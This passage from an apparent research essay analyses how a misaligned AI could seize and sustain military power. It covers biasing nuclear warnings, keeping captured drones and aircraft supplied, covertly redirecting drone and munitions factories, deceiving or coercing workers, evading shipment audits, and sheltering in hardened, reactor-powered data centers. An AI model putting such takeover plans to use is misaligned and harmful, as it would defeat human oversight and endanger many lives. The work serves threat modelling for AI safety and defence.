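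Old equipment has its own dangers, as the failure in Wyoming showed. New systems could be more reliable and better encrypted, but they also contain more software to write, check and update, and an AI may do some of that work. Putting more of the system on modern networks would also make it harder to isolate, as Fearon recommends doing.

Fujimoto and Benz report that the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces includes plans to integrate nuclear command. Maven is central to the same effort. This does not mean that Maven will be able to order a nuclear strike, but an AI in the wider network could influence what nuclear commanders believe about a conventional war, and therefore how they interpret a warning.

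NTI's *Cyber Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) advises nuclear states to give their leaders more time to evaluate a situation before they consider using nuclear weapons. Extra time would let officers call radar stations, question allies and compare an AI's account with the original data.

Checking satellite data against radar data would offer less protection if the same AI interpreted both. Suppose satellites and radars each have a 1 percent chance of showing a false attack at a given moment. If they fail independently, both will show one only 0.01 percent of the time. If a single AI interprets both and has a 1 percent chance of inventing an attack, the president could see two matching false warnings 100 times as often.

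## How long captured weapons stay usable

An AI that got past an arsenal's locks, codes and guards would still have to keep the weapons working. Every weapon needs some mix of fuel, power, spare parts, repair and ammunition. The owners normally provide these, and they would stop once they realized they had lost control. No AI has been in this position, but insurgents, armies and revolutionary governments have, and their experience gives a rough idea of how quickly different weapons break down or run out of supplies.

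### Trucks, rifles and ammunition

In June 2014, the extremist group Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and much of the Iraqi army's equipment there. Iraq's prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, later said the army had lost 2,300 Humvees in Mosul alone, according to Arab News' *Iraq ‘lost 2,300 Humvee armored vehicles in Mosul’* (2015). A journalist reported on June 10 that some of these armored trucks were already in Syria. The group later filled Humvees with explosives and used them in waves of suicide attacks, including at Ramadi, according to Business Insider's *ISIS is turning US Humvees into Iraq's worst nightmare*. A truck or attack drone that only has to survive a one-way trip needs very little upkeep.

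Conflict Armament Research, which sends investigators into war zones to trace weapons, tracked the smaller items. Its *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) covers more than 40,000 items that Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces recovered from Islamic State. The group immediately sent weapons from the Mosul area to its siege of Kobane, a Kurdish-held city in northern Syria. When investigators reached Kobane in February 2015, just after the siege, they found a rocket and a machine gun that Bulgaria had sold to the Iraqi defense ministry, and 19 boxes of ammunition that Serbia had supplied for Iraqi forces in 2004.

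Islamic State's weapons lasted much longer than its ammunition. More than 60 percent of the weapons dated from before 1990 and less than 2 percent from 2010 or later, while more than 15 percent of the ammunition dated from 2010 or later. After 2014, the group stopped capturing large quantities of arms. Conflict Armament Research found that it increasingly relied on other sources of ammunition, especially foreign supplies meant for Syrian rebels. An AI with captured guns or missile launchers would likewise need a continuing supply of ammunition or missiles.

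The group had more trouble with some of its heavy weapons. It used old Soviet-designed tanks, but Amnesty International's *Taking Stock* (2015) found no evidence that it had fought with the American Abrams tanks it captured, and it apparently destroyed all of them. The Washington Times (2014) had reported videos of the group operating Abrams tanks, but getting a tank to move is much easier than keeping it in combat. A military analyst quoted by the newspaper called the group's captured howitzers very simple to maintain and operate.

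Besides breakdowns, the group lost vehicles to airstrikes, which had destroyed 184 of its Humvees, 58 tanks and nearly 700 other vehicles by January 2015, according to Suciu (2015) in *Cold War Weaponry and Modern Military Hardware*. Nobody knows how long those vehicles would otherwise have lasted.

Libya's weapons spread further. By some estimates, its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had up to a million Kalashnikov rifles when civil war broke out in 2011, and most of the stockpiles were unguarded. The weapons helped fuel a rebellion in northern Mali the next year, according to ADF's *Libyan Cease-Fire Could Renew Arms Trafficking Across Borders* (2022), an article in a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command. UN investigators found that illicit transfers from Libya had involved more than 12 countries, RFE/RL reported in 2013. Between 2011 and 2016, Libya and its neighbors intercepted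 more than 1,100 weapons known or suspected to come from Libyan stocks, about one for every 900 rifles if Gaddafi had a million. Eleven years after the war began, his guns were still circulating in the region because they last so long, according to ADF's *Illegal Weapons Flowing Back Into Sahel* (2022).

The weapons that last longest would be the least useful to an AI. A rifle needs a person to carry and fire it, so captured rifles would add nothing to the weapons an AI could command over a network. Those weapons contain batteries, engines, sensors and radios, which need more maintenance than a rifle does.

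### Tanks and aircraft

Ukraine used captured tanks much more successfully than Islamic State did. In October 2022, the British Ministry of Defence estimated that Ukraine had captured at least 440 Russian tanks and about 650 other armored vehicles since the invasion that February. Captured tanks may have made up more than half of Ukraine's tank fleet. Some Ukrainian units were still using captured armor against the Russian army years later.

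Many of the Russian tanks Ukraine captured belonged to Soviet-designed families it already used, so it had crews who could drive them, workshops that could repair them and ammunition that fitted their guns. An AI that took over an army with its depots and crews still at work would be in a similar position. If it captured only the weapons, it would be closer to Islamic State, which captured Abrams tanks without that support.

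When the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021, the Taliban inherited both simple and complicated equipment. The government's forces had about $7.1 billion worth of equipment from the United States at the time. US-funded equipment, weapons and bases now form the core of the Taliban's security forces, according to the *Final Report* (2025) of SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. SIGAR's staff could not examine any of the equipment after the takeover. It included more than 40,000 vehicles, whose condition the Pentagon described as unknown, according to The Blaze.

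Few of the Afghan air force's aircraft reached the Taliban in working order. Two weeks before the takeover, the air force had 162 American-supplied aircraft, 131 of them usable. The Denver Gazette reports that Afghan pilots flew 64 aircraft to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, and The Blaze reports that 78 were left disabled at Kabul airport.

The Afghan air force was in trouble even before the collapse because it depended on foreign contractors for much of its maintenance. As they left, the share of its Black Hawk helicopters ready to fly fell to 39 percent in June 2021, about half the level of the previous two months. Ware reports in *Taliban has learned to use some US helicopters, planes left in Afghanistan* that the Taliban have since learned to use some of the aircraft. But a captured Black Hawk crashed during a training flight in Kabul in September 2022, killing three people.

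Iran kept complicated aircraft flying for much longer. Before its 1979 revolution, it bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States, along with long-range Phoenix missiles and ten years of spare parts. The United States then cut off supplies. When Iraq invaded in 1980, Iran reinstated American-trained pilots whom the new government had removed. Iran claims that its F-14s shot down at least 160 Iraqi aircraft.

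The Iranians kept some F-14s flying by stripping others for parts, copying some components and smuggling in others through front companies. In Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026), Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute says they used up their large stock of parts very quickly and fired almost all of their Phoenix missiles during the war. When the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had them shredded so that Iran could not get their parts.

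Estimates of Iran's operational F-14s vary. Nadimi says Iran kept 20 to 30 operational during the war with Iraq, but a 1984 CIA report cited in The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* counted only 10 to 15 of the remaining 70 as operational. The aviation historian Tom Cooper thinks about ten were still operational before the 2026 war. Israeli airstrikes during that war destroyed several on the ground, and perhaps all that were left.

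The CIA counted only 14 to 21 percent of Iran's F-14s as still working five years after American support ended. Iran had a whole country's engineers and had prepared to own these aircraft, so an AI that suddenly captured a fleet of fighters would probably do worse at first. But even a small fraction of a modern air force could do a lot of damage, and the F-14s show that a complicated weapon can stay dangerous for decades if its owner is willing to sacrifice most of the fleet.

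### Upkeep with the owners' help

The United States struggles to keep its own most advanced fighters ready. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal 2021, but only 44 percent in fiscal 2025. The share of time they could perform all of their missions fell from 38 to 25 percent. If the 2025 rates applied to the whole American fleet of just over 800, about 350 aircraft could perform at least one of their missions at any given moment, and about 200 could perform all of them.

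The Pentagon's F-35 office blames the jet's low readiness on slow repairs, corrosion and a shortage of spare parts. The Government Accountability Office found about 4,300 parts waiting for repair in 2019 and more than 10,000 by 2023. The F-35 office now hopes to raise the main readiness rate to 80 percent by 2030, which would cost $13.7 billion more than planned.

Some of these repairs depend on technical data that the manufacturers have not shared. For example, military maintainers cannot fix significant corrosion on the F-35 without contractors. An AI that got into the contractors' computers might obtain this data. But manufacturers cannot make enough canopies, and the AI would also be short of mechanics to fit them.

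Drones also need many people. In 2011, the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, including mechanics, pilots and analysts who watched the video. An AI could do the work of the pilots and analysts, which is a large share of the labor, but not the work of the mechanics. It would also need fuel deliveries. In Afghanistan, SIGAR, the US inspector general for reconstruction there, found that corrupt members of the security forces were involved in stealing half of all the fuel, and concluded that operations would stop without fuel.

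### Missiles, batteries and launch crews

In a major war, missiles may run out before the aircraft that carry them break down. CSIS ran a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan about two dozen times and published its findings in 2023. The American side typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks and used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week. An AI attacking a few government buildings would use far fewer missiles than a great power at war, but one that had to fight a foreign navy would face the same shortage. Manufacturers need many months to make more.

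Small drones run on lithium batteries, which wear out faster when stored fully charged, so a well-run depot keeps them partly charged and tops them up before an attack. Charging them takes little electricity. If each drone's battery holds 0.2 kilowatt-hours, charging 1,000 of them from empty takes 200 kilowatt-hours, about as much as the batteries of three electric cars hold. An AI would find it harder to get people to prepare the drones than to get the electricity.

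A worked example shows how long a captured drone force might last. Say an AI seizes 10,000 one-way attack drones, of which 8,000 work. It uses *u* drones a day and receives *r* new ones, and a share *d* of the remaining stock becomes unusable each day because of dead batteries, accidents or the owners' attacks. If the AI starts with *S* working drones and uses them faster than it receives them, they will last

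*T* = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dS*/(*u* − *r*)) days.

The table sets *d* at 2 percent and assumes that one person can prepare and launch ten drones a day.

| Drones used each day | New drones each day | Days until they run out | People needed to launch them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 14 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 48 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 29 | 20 |

By using fewer drones each day, the AI could fight longer with a much smaller crew, but it would lose more of its stock to decay. At 200 a day, about 2,100 of the 8,000 drones would fail before use, compared with about 600 at 1,000 a day. If the owners bombed the depots and destroyed 10 percent of the remaining stock each day, the slower campaign would last 16 days instead of 29. New supplies would help most if they nearly matched what the AI uses, but factories would have to keep delivering to it.

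### Whether a week would be enough

Upkeep would matter much less if the AI could win within days, as coup plotters sometimes do. The weapons it captured would work best on the first day, when they were fully fueled, stocked with ammunition and newly inspected by their crews.

A military can also get more out of some of its weapons for a short time by concentrating its resources on them. The F-35 flew in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Douglas Birkey of the Mitchell Institute, an American think tank that promotes air power, said its performance there showed what the aircraft can do when it gets priority for spare parts, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025*. Other aircraft may have to wait for parts as a result, but an AI planning a one-week campaign would not need to care.

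An AI with installed access could prepare in ways that Islamic State could not. If the military had put it in charge of supplies, it could order extra batteries and spare parts, schedule repairs to finish on the right day, and move drones closer to their targets. The military would pay for this and might welcome the improved readiness. An AI that broke in from outside would have to take the weapons in whatever condition it found them, or alter the logistics orders and risk discovery.

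Even a short campaign would have to leave the AI with lasting control. Islamic State besieged Kobane for more than four months with the help of captured weapons but never took the whole city. If people kept resisting after the first week, the AI would have fewer weapons each day, while its opponents could bring in forces from elsewhere. The AI might try to hold out until it had built its own machines, but that took nine months in the earlier example, even with a stock of robots that doubled every month. The drone force in the table, which lasts 48 days, would cover less than a fifth of that time.

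### An AI with no hands

Insurgents who capture an advanced weapon usually have plenty of people but lack the knowledge to use it. An AI would have the knowledge but no one to make physical repairs. It could learn the manuals for every weapon in an arsenal, fly many aircraft at once if their controls accepted its commands, and diagnose a faulty engine from sensor data. It would not need pilot training like the session in Kabul in which three people died. But it could not replace the faulty engine, and a loose cable that a soldier could fix in a minute might put a drone out of action permanently.

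Untrained people could probably do many simple maintenance jobs by following the AI's instructions, as the factory workers in *AI 2027* do. They would do worse at jobs that depend on practice, such as handling explosives or repairing a jet engine.

At first, an AI could get this help most easily through deception. A mechanic who receives a work order from the usual computer has no reason to ask whether an AI or an officer decided on it, and could keep an AI's weapons ready for months without suspecting anything. The deception would be much harder to keep up once the weapons attacked the mechanic's own government.

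Needing many people would also make a plot harder to hide. If each person who prepares the drones independently has a 2 percent chance of becoming suspicious and raising the alarm, the chance that nobody does is 13 percent for a crew of 100 and 67 percent for a crew of 20. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would therefore have a reason to choose a smaller attack, although it could also tell each person so little that hardly anyone would have grounds for suspicion.

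Ukraine showed how an attacker can prepare weapons in advance so that nobody has to be beside them at launch. In June 2025, its security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones hidden in wooden cabins on trucks. The cabin roofs opened by remote control near the bases, and the drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying. People had spent about a year and a half planning the operation and preparing the equipment, and pilots flew the drones remotely with some help from software. An AI could take over the piloting much more easily than the months of building, smuggling and loading.

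An AI could also pay or threaten people to keep the weapons working. Iran's government deeply distrusted the air force it had to rely on. According to the CIA report described in The Space Review, the government attached political advisers to air bases, bribed key officers with consumer goods and exploited the rivalry between officers and technicians. The F-14s kept flying under this arrangement. An AI without police or loyal supporters would find it harder to apply such pressure, but it could watch workers through cameras and pay them well if it had stolen enough money.

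Unwilling workers can resist by leaving, working slowly, or damaging equipment and blaming normal wear. The Afghan pilots who fled took their aircraft with them. An AI might notice a badly fitted part if the weapon had a sensor in the right place, but it would have to check many parts. People who believed the AI intended to kill everyone would have little reason to obey its threats, so it would probably have to convince them cooperating would save them.

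Robots could eventually remove the need for human helpers. Companies already sell docking stations that recharge small surveillance drones automatically, and an army could buy similar equipment for attack drones, along with machines that load them. This would save soldiers work, but it would also make the drones easier for an AI to use after capturing them. General repair is much harder to automate because each breakdown is different and mechanics often have to work in cramped spaces. There are also far too few humanoid robots today to maintain a large military, and the robots themselves would need batteries, spare parts and repairs.

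## Whether drone and munitions factories could be redirected

A captured drone force that would otherwise run out in weeks could fight much longer if factories kept replacing its losses. States competing in military AI are already paying for these factories, so an AI would not have to build them. But it would have to control what they produced and where the products went, and in 2026 most of that work still involves people.

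### How drones are made in 2026

Arsenal-1 is a new Ohio plant owned by Anduril, the company behind the Lattice platform. Workers there build the Fury, an uncrewed jet for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, almost entirely by hand. When reporters toured the plant in March, the Fury line had 22 workstations, about 30 workers and no robots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). John Malone, who runs Fury production, described the line as "definitely automation-free to start".

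Malone used to work at Tesla, where an attempt to automate everything threatened Model 3 production and the company ended up building cars in a tent. *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that he expects the first workers to show Anduril which jobs are worth automating. With one shift, a jet spends five days at each station, or about 110 working days on the line, and the plant can finish 50 a year. Three shifts could make 150 a year, though as of March Anduril didn't have orders for that many. The plant had about 140 workers when it finished its first Fury in July (Donaldson, *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone*, 2026) and more than 300 by October (J News Network, *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees*, 2026).

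Russia's Alabuga plant, in Tatarstan, works on a much larger scale, making the Geran, a long-range attack drone based on the Iranian Shahed. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026) used satellite images to track the plant's growth from two unfinished buildings in 2021 to as many as 116 buildings. CSIS cites reports that it makes more than 5,500 drones a month, while Ukrainian military intelligence puts the figure at 3,000, according to Il Post's *La fabbrica di droni russa che sta cambiando la guerra* (2026). Vivdych (2026), in *Russia's secret drone math*, describes leaked plans for a carbon fiber plant that could supply bodies for 28,000 more drones a year, raising output by 78 percent. Those figures imply that Russia now makes about 36,000 a year, or 3,000 a month, which matches the lower estimate.

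Russian state television described "hundreds of machines, thousands of employees" at Alabuga, according to Meduza's *Russian state TV touts boys and girls assembling attack drones* (2025). Leaked documents show plans for more than 2,600 workers in 2025, when the target was 6,000 drones a year, according to the Associated Press' *Africans recruited to work in Russia say they were duped*. At those numbers, each drone would take about five months of one person's work. Output has since passed the target and the workforce has grown, so the labor per drone may now be quite different.

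Many small, scattered companies make Ukraine's drones, working in secret under the threat of bombing and in some cases abroad. Il Post reports that they adapt quickly but are short of money compared with Russia's arms industry. Much of the assembly is simple enough for amateurs. One volunteer project teaches civilians online to assemble attack drones at home, then collects and tests the finished drones. An AI could recruit people in the same way.

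China publishes little about its military drone plants, but its civilian electronics industry shows how much factory work can be automated. The electronics company Xiaomi says its Beijing phone factory runs around the clock with very few people on the lines and can make about 10 million phones a year. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than all other countries combined. Factories like Xiaomi's could make a drone's circuit boards with little human help, even if people then assembled the drone by hand.

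### Tracing a drone and a shell back to their suppliers

A small attack drone needs a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a few chips. A workshop can easily replace a missing frame but not a missing motor, because the motors contain strong rare-earth magnets and China makes about 90 percent of the world's supply of those magnets. Chinese companies also make most of the battery cells. The explosive charge usually comes from a different factory, so a drone plant usually can't make a complete weapon on its own.

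A refusal to supply parts can quickly hurt a manufacturer. In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, and cut it off from its only battery supplier. Skydio limited customers to one battery per drone and did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. In April 2025, China began requiring export licenses for some rare-earth magnets. The next month, Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it was short of them. Even a customer with plenty of money can have trouble finding substitutes, as the Pentagon did when the parts shortage delayed its Drone Dominance orders.

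In *Russia lifts lid on secretive drone factory* (Sebastian, Cotovio and colleagues, 2025), Alabuga's director, Timur Shagivaleev, describes "complete localisation" at his plant, with aluminum bars coming in and finished engines going out. Outside experts were surprised to see engines being made there. But Il Post reports that Ukrainians who took apart an unexploded Geran-4, a newer model, found a Chinese jet engine and chips from the American company Texas Instruments. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, believes Russia could not keep up its pace of drone production without Chinese parts (Ukrinform, *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*).

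The American chips are also evidence that a refusal to supply parts can fail, since they reach Russia by the thousands despite sanctions. An AI with stolen money might be able to buy small, common parts through middlemen too, but it would have more trouble buying tons of explosives this way.

An artillery shell has fewer parts than a drone, and machines do more of the work. General Dynamics opened a plant in Mesquite, Texas, in 2024 to make 30,000 steel shell bodies a month with about 350 workers, or about 86 per worker, though the plant fell behind schedule. An AI that controlled a plant like this would have only empty shell bodies. In the United States, these usually go to a plant in Iowa, where workers fill them with explosive. The country stopped making TNT, a common filling, in 1986 and came to depend on imports, mainly from Poland. A new American TNT plant in Kentucky is not due until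 2028.

The gun also needs propellant to fire the shell. Its main ingredient is nitrocellulose, which manufacturers make from wood pulp or short cotton fibers called linters. In 2024, the head of the German arms company Rheinmetall said that Europe bought more than 70 percent of its linters from China. That March, the European commissioner Thierry Breton said that Chinese deliveries had stopped a few months earlier. The shortage of linters was limiting Europe's ammunition production, even though Europe had steel and factories.

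If every supplier refused to deliver, a plant could keep working only until its scarcest input ran out. Suppose it makes 1,000 drones a day and has enough chips for 90 days, motors for 60 and batteries for 20. It would make 20,000 more drones before running out of batteries.

### What an AI would need to control

An AI could try to redirect a weapons factory by placing orders, since a factory makes what its customers order and pay for. Alabuga's main customer, the Russian defense ministry, also finances its drone production, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Who is making Russia's drones*. An AI installed in such a ministry's purchasing system could place an order that looked genuine because it came through the usual channel and was paid for with real money. An intruder without that access would have to fake the order, the payment and the answers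 to the plant's questions.

The AI might also want to change the design. Many factories already work from files that someone else sends them. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an earlier interview with Patel, Shulman gave the example of Nvidia, which designs AI chips but sends the instructions to another company, TSMC, which makes them. A new version of a drone would not surprise workers either. Alabuga has dropped the Geran-3 and now makes the Geran-4 and Geran-5, according to Aris (2026) in *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*.

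Arsenal-1 should be especially easy to switch between products. Anduril has avoided large fixed equipment there so that it can rearrange the line, and it planned to add a small interceptor drone, a cruise missile and a classified weapon by the end of 2026. The lack of fixed equipment also leaves an AI with few machines to take over. It could alter the technicians' instructions and the jet's software, but it would still depend on the technicians for assembly work such as installing a wing.

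Finished weapons also have to reach the AI. Someone loads them onto a truck, someone else signs for them, and a military unit may be waiting. An AI in charge of logistics could send some to a different depot and record this as a routine transfer. This would be easier in peacetime, when containers of drones might sit unopened for months, than in a war, when soldiers would notice within days that their drones had not arrived.

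### Hidden and open redirection

Redirection of a factory can be open, where the managers know they are working for an AI, or hidden, where they believe they are filling a military order. The hidden form worries people who fear a buildup, because suppliers would still deliver, the government would still pay, workers would still come in and air defenses would still protect the site. If the AI controlled the software in the drones the army was already buying, it would not need an unusual order.

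People can end up making weapons without having agreed to, as some did at Alabuga. Faragasso and Albright (2024) found in *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone* that the project used "motorboat" manufacturing as a cover and did not tell recruits they might build attack drones. Some of the African women the Associated Press interviewed had expected to work in hospitality or catering. They learned the truth when they arrived because anyone on the line can see that the product is a drone, but workers cannot see who will eventually command it.

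Specialization makes it even harder for workers to notice. Malone expects that each technician at Arsenal-1 will eventually need to know only two and a half days' worth of work. A worker who installs fuel lines would have no reason to wonder about a change in the communications software. Engineers, test pilots and the government inspectors who accept finished weapons would be much more likely to notice.

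Auditors could also catch an AI that diverted weapons. Suppose it sends 40 truckloads of drones to the wrong place, and auditors follow a random one in every 100 truckloads to its destination. They would have a 67 percent chance of missing all 40. If they followed one in 20, that chance would fall to 13 percent. These checks would be useless if the auditors only compared records that the AI had written, and they would find nothing if the AI delivered the drones where the army wanted them and took control of them later.

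Redirecting a factory openly would be much harder, because once people knew, suppliers could stop deliveries, workers could leave and the armed forces could bomb the plant.

Russia has kept an unhappy workforce producing drones, but it relied on the powers of a state to do so. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026) reports that Alabuga's security service can search students' phones, that psychologists question staff about their patriotism, and that students who leave must repay their tuition and other costs. At least 23 air defense positions surround the site.

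Even with this support, Alabuga had serious trouble finding workers. Faragasso and Albright cite a December 2022 letter in which a manager complained that a lack of staff had disrupted the drone project, which had hired only 16 of the 479 people it needed. The quality of the work may have suffered too. The Associated Press analyzed about 2,000 Shahed attacks in 2024 and found that about 95 percent of the drones hit no discernible target. Albright thinks poor workmanship may be part of the reason, but better Ukrainian defenses and the use of decoys could also explain it.

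### What happened when Detroit converted

American carmakers built more than three million cars in 1941. In February 1942, the government stopped civilian car production, and the industry turned to trucks, tanks, guns and aircraft engines. The change was quickest where the military product resembled the civilian one, as with trucks. Aircraft took much longer, even for Ford, with its experience in mass production.

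Ford started building a bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, in the spring of 1941. It completed its first B-24 in September 1942, about 17 months later, but had made only 56 by the end of that year. It did not reach a rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944. The workforce peaked at more than 42,000 in 1943. Ford had the government's money and full support throughout, and nobody was trying to stop it.

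Anduril took almost exactly as long with Arsenal-1, which produced its first Fury jet 18 months after the company announced the plant. It took that long even though a Fury is much simpler than a B-24 and Anduril had already built some in California. Computers and modern machine tools have therefore not made it quick to start a new aircraft factory. AI engineers might shorten the design work and predict problems on the line, but they would still have to wait for buildings, equipment and trained workers.

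This history makes it unlikely that an AI could secretly turn a car plant into a drone plant. Thousands of people would have to know about the conversion, which would probably take more than a year. An AI that redirected a plant already making drones would avoid most of this delay. A military buildup would therefore help a misaligned AI most by creating factories, trained workers and supply contracts for the products the AI would want.

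### If robots did the work

General-purpose robots would make both covert and open redirection easier. A plant run by robots would have few workers to deceive, and the AI could change what the robots did by sending them new software. If the AI redirected the plant openly, the robots would not quit or sabotage their work out of loyalty to people.

Factories have only begun to use such robots. In a trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, humanoid robots from the American company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure reported in 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. The work was useful, but it was a single repetitive task, and people and conventional machines did nearly everything else in the plant.

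Building a Fury would be harder for a robot. Malone says that hydraulics, fuel systems and electronics cause the most quality problems, and much of that work involves fitting flexible or awkward parts. He is considering robots first for painting, small assemblies and moving the aircraft between stations. More than four million conventional robot arms are in use worldwide, far more than humanoids, but they usually need people to change their tools and supply parts. An AI that captured a factory full of these arms could stop production immediately but would need human help to start making something new.

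Robots in the final assembly plant would not remove the need for suppliers, either. In the earlier example, a drone plant with no human workers would still stop after 20 days if the battery maker refused to deliver. To keep it running, the AI would also have to control the battery plant, the magnet plant, the explosives plant and the transport between them, or the people there would have to keep believing they were supplying an army.

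## Whether protected military sites could shelter a rogue AI

An AI that controlled a drone factory would lose it once people shut down the computers the AI ran on, so it would need computers that people could not or would not unplug or bomb. Armed forces already have a few sites designed to keep running through a nuclear attack, and they now want AI data centers on their bases. A military buildup might therefore give a misaligned AI protected computers as well as weapons.

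### What a hardened site offers

Cheyenne Mountain, in Colorado, is the best-known hardened site in the United States. The military built it as a command center for NORAD. It opened fully in 1967 and now serves as a backup command center and training site, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Cheyenne Mountain Space Force Station*.

Rock is the Cheyenne Mountain Complex's main protection. Sanchez's *21st Security Forces stand guard over Cheyenne Mountain Complex* places it 2,000 feet (about 600 meters) inside granite, with a squadron of security troops guarding the tunnels. Lee's *CMAFS* explains that the 15 buildings rest on more than 1,300 springs, so they can move separately from the rock during an explosion or earthquake. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen operate America's fortress* adds that the site can support itself once its blast doors close. The heaviest doors weigh 25 tons each.

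A hardened site can also protect computers from an electromagnetic pulse, an electronics-destroying burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) puts the pulse's peak strength at about 50,000 volts per meter. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce that to 5,000 volts per meter. The US military standard for critical command sites calls for about 80 decibels of shielding at most of the relevant frequencies, which would reduce the peak to 5 volts per meter.

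Every underground site needs openings for people, air, cables and waste heat, and its weakest points may be where these reach the surface. When the United States bombed Iran's buried uranium plant at Fordow in June 2025, it aimed 12 of its largest conventional bombs at two ventilation shafts. Analysts disagreed about how much damage the bombs did.

### Data centers and reactors on military land

In March 2026, the US Army named the first companies to build data centers on its bases. Carlyle will build one at Fort Bliss, Texas, and CyrusOne another at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah, on 50-year leases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). 李's *以土地换算力*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, puts the investment at about $2 billion per center and the opening dates in fiscal 2027 and 2029. The Army will receive computing power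 in exchange for the land. The companies will finance, build and operate the centers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*.

AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers* reports that the Air Force has offered about 3,100 acres at five bases for projects of at least 100 megawatts. The Air Force intended the projects for commercial rather than military use, according to Mesch (2025) in *Air Force planning to lease land at bases for commercial AI*.

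These projects would put an AI behind guards and a fence, but probably not in a bunker, since companies normally build data centers above ground. The bases are also becoming harder to cut off from power. In November 2026, the Army offered land at nine bases for power plants, preferably with data centers beside them. Each site must be able to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it on for at least 14 days (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*).

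A broader Pentagon plan, FORTRESS, would have major bases maintain their own electricity, water, fuel and communications for at least 90 days. One motive is fear of cyberattacks and sabotage, according to *Pentagon orders bases to plan for 90 days without the grid* (Lin, 2026). The Pentagon is assessing about 500 installations but has announced no deadline for meeting the full standard (Kumar, 2026, *Pentagon Launches FORTRESS Initiative to Make Major U.S. Bases Self-Sufficient*).

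Some of this power will come from small nuclear reactors. The Army's Janus program has chosen five companies to build them at five bases, with up to $2.2 billion of government money. The Army expects the program to produce more than 20 reactors, according to its *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026), and aims to have the first running by September 2028. One company does not plan to start operating until the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *US Army selects five microreactor techs for deployment* (2026). Two of the five bases, Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, are also among the nine where the Army has invited data centers.

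China publishes much less about comparable projects. In January 2025, the *Financial Times* described satellite images of a huge military command center under construction near Beijing, with deep excavations that experts thought would hold hardened bunkers. The center might one day house AI computers, but there is no public evidence that it will. The Chinese technology company Tencent has put a large civilian data center in tunnels dug into hills in Guizhou province, which shows that China can build data centers inside rock.

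### How long the power would last

A site that draws 10 megawatts uses 240,000 kilowatt-hours a day. A liter of diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 37 percent of it into electricity. The site would therefore burn

240,000 / 3.7 ≈ 65,000 liters a day,

or about two tanker trucks' worth.

Ten megawatts would run about 5,000 recent AI chips, assuming each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. If a copy of a large model needs eight chips and can work on 50 tasks at once, the site could handle about 31,000 tasks at a time. That might be plenty for directing a captured army, but ten megawatts would be far too little to train a leading AI model, because the largest data centers draw hundreds of megawatts.

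Military Wiki, a volunteer-edited encyclopedia, lists 1.9 million liters of diesel at Cheyenne Mountain and six generators with a combined output of 10.5 megawatts. The generators could power a 10-megawatt data center, with only 0.5 megawatts left for the rest of the complex. The table shows how long the fuel would last for sites of different sizes.

| Power used | AI chips | Diesel per day | Time on Cheyenne Mountain's fuel | Fuel needed for 90 days |
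|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 megawatts | 50 | 650 liters | 8 years | 58,500 liters |
| 10 megawatts | 5,000 | 65,000 liters | 29 days | 5.85 million liters |
| 100 megawatts | 50,000 | 650,000 liters | 3 days | 58.5 million liters |

Most sites store less fuel relative to their needs. The journalist James Bamford reported in 2012 that the National Security Agency's Utah Data Center, which was to draw 65 megawatts, would have three days of fuel. A large AI running on diesel would therefore depend on deliveries that people could stop. A small backup copy could run for years if the fuel did not spoil, but it could do much less.

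A reactor could power a site for much longer than its stored diesel. One of the 20-megawatt Janus reactors could run the 10-megawatt site with half its output. Another Janus design, by Westinghouse, is supposed to run for eight years without refueling, during which diesel generators at a 10-megawatt site would burn about 190 million liters. In the earlier example, an AI whose robots doubled every month needed nine months to build 5 million of them. Cheyenne Mountain's diesel would run out in the first month, but a reactor could supply power for all nine.

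The AI would still need people to keep the reactor running. Under the Janus program, contractors will own and operate the reactors, and their staff could shut one down even if the AI had cut off everyone outside the base.

Cooling would be another weak point. Cheyenne Mountain has a water reservoir of about 17 million liters that absorbs heat. Ten megawatts of computers would warm it by about 12°C a day, so within a few days the site would have to release the heat outside, through equipment that people could block or bomb.

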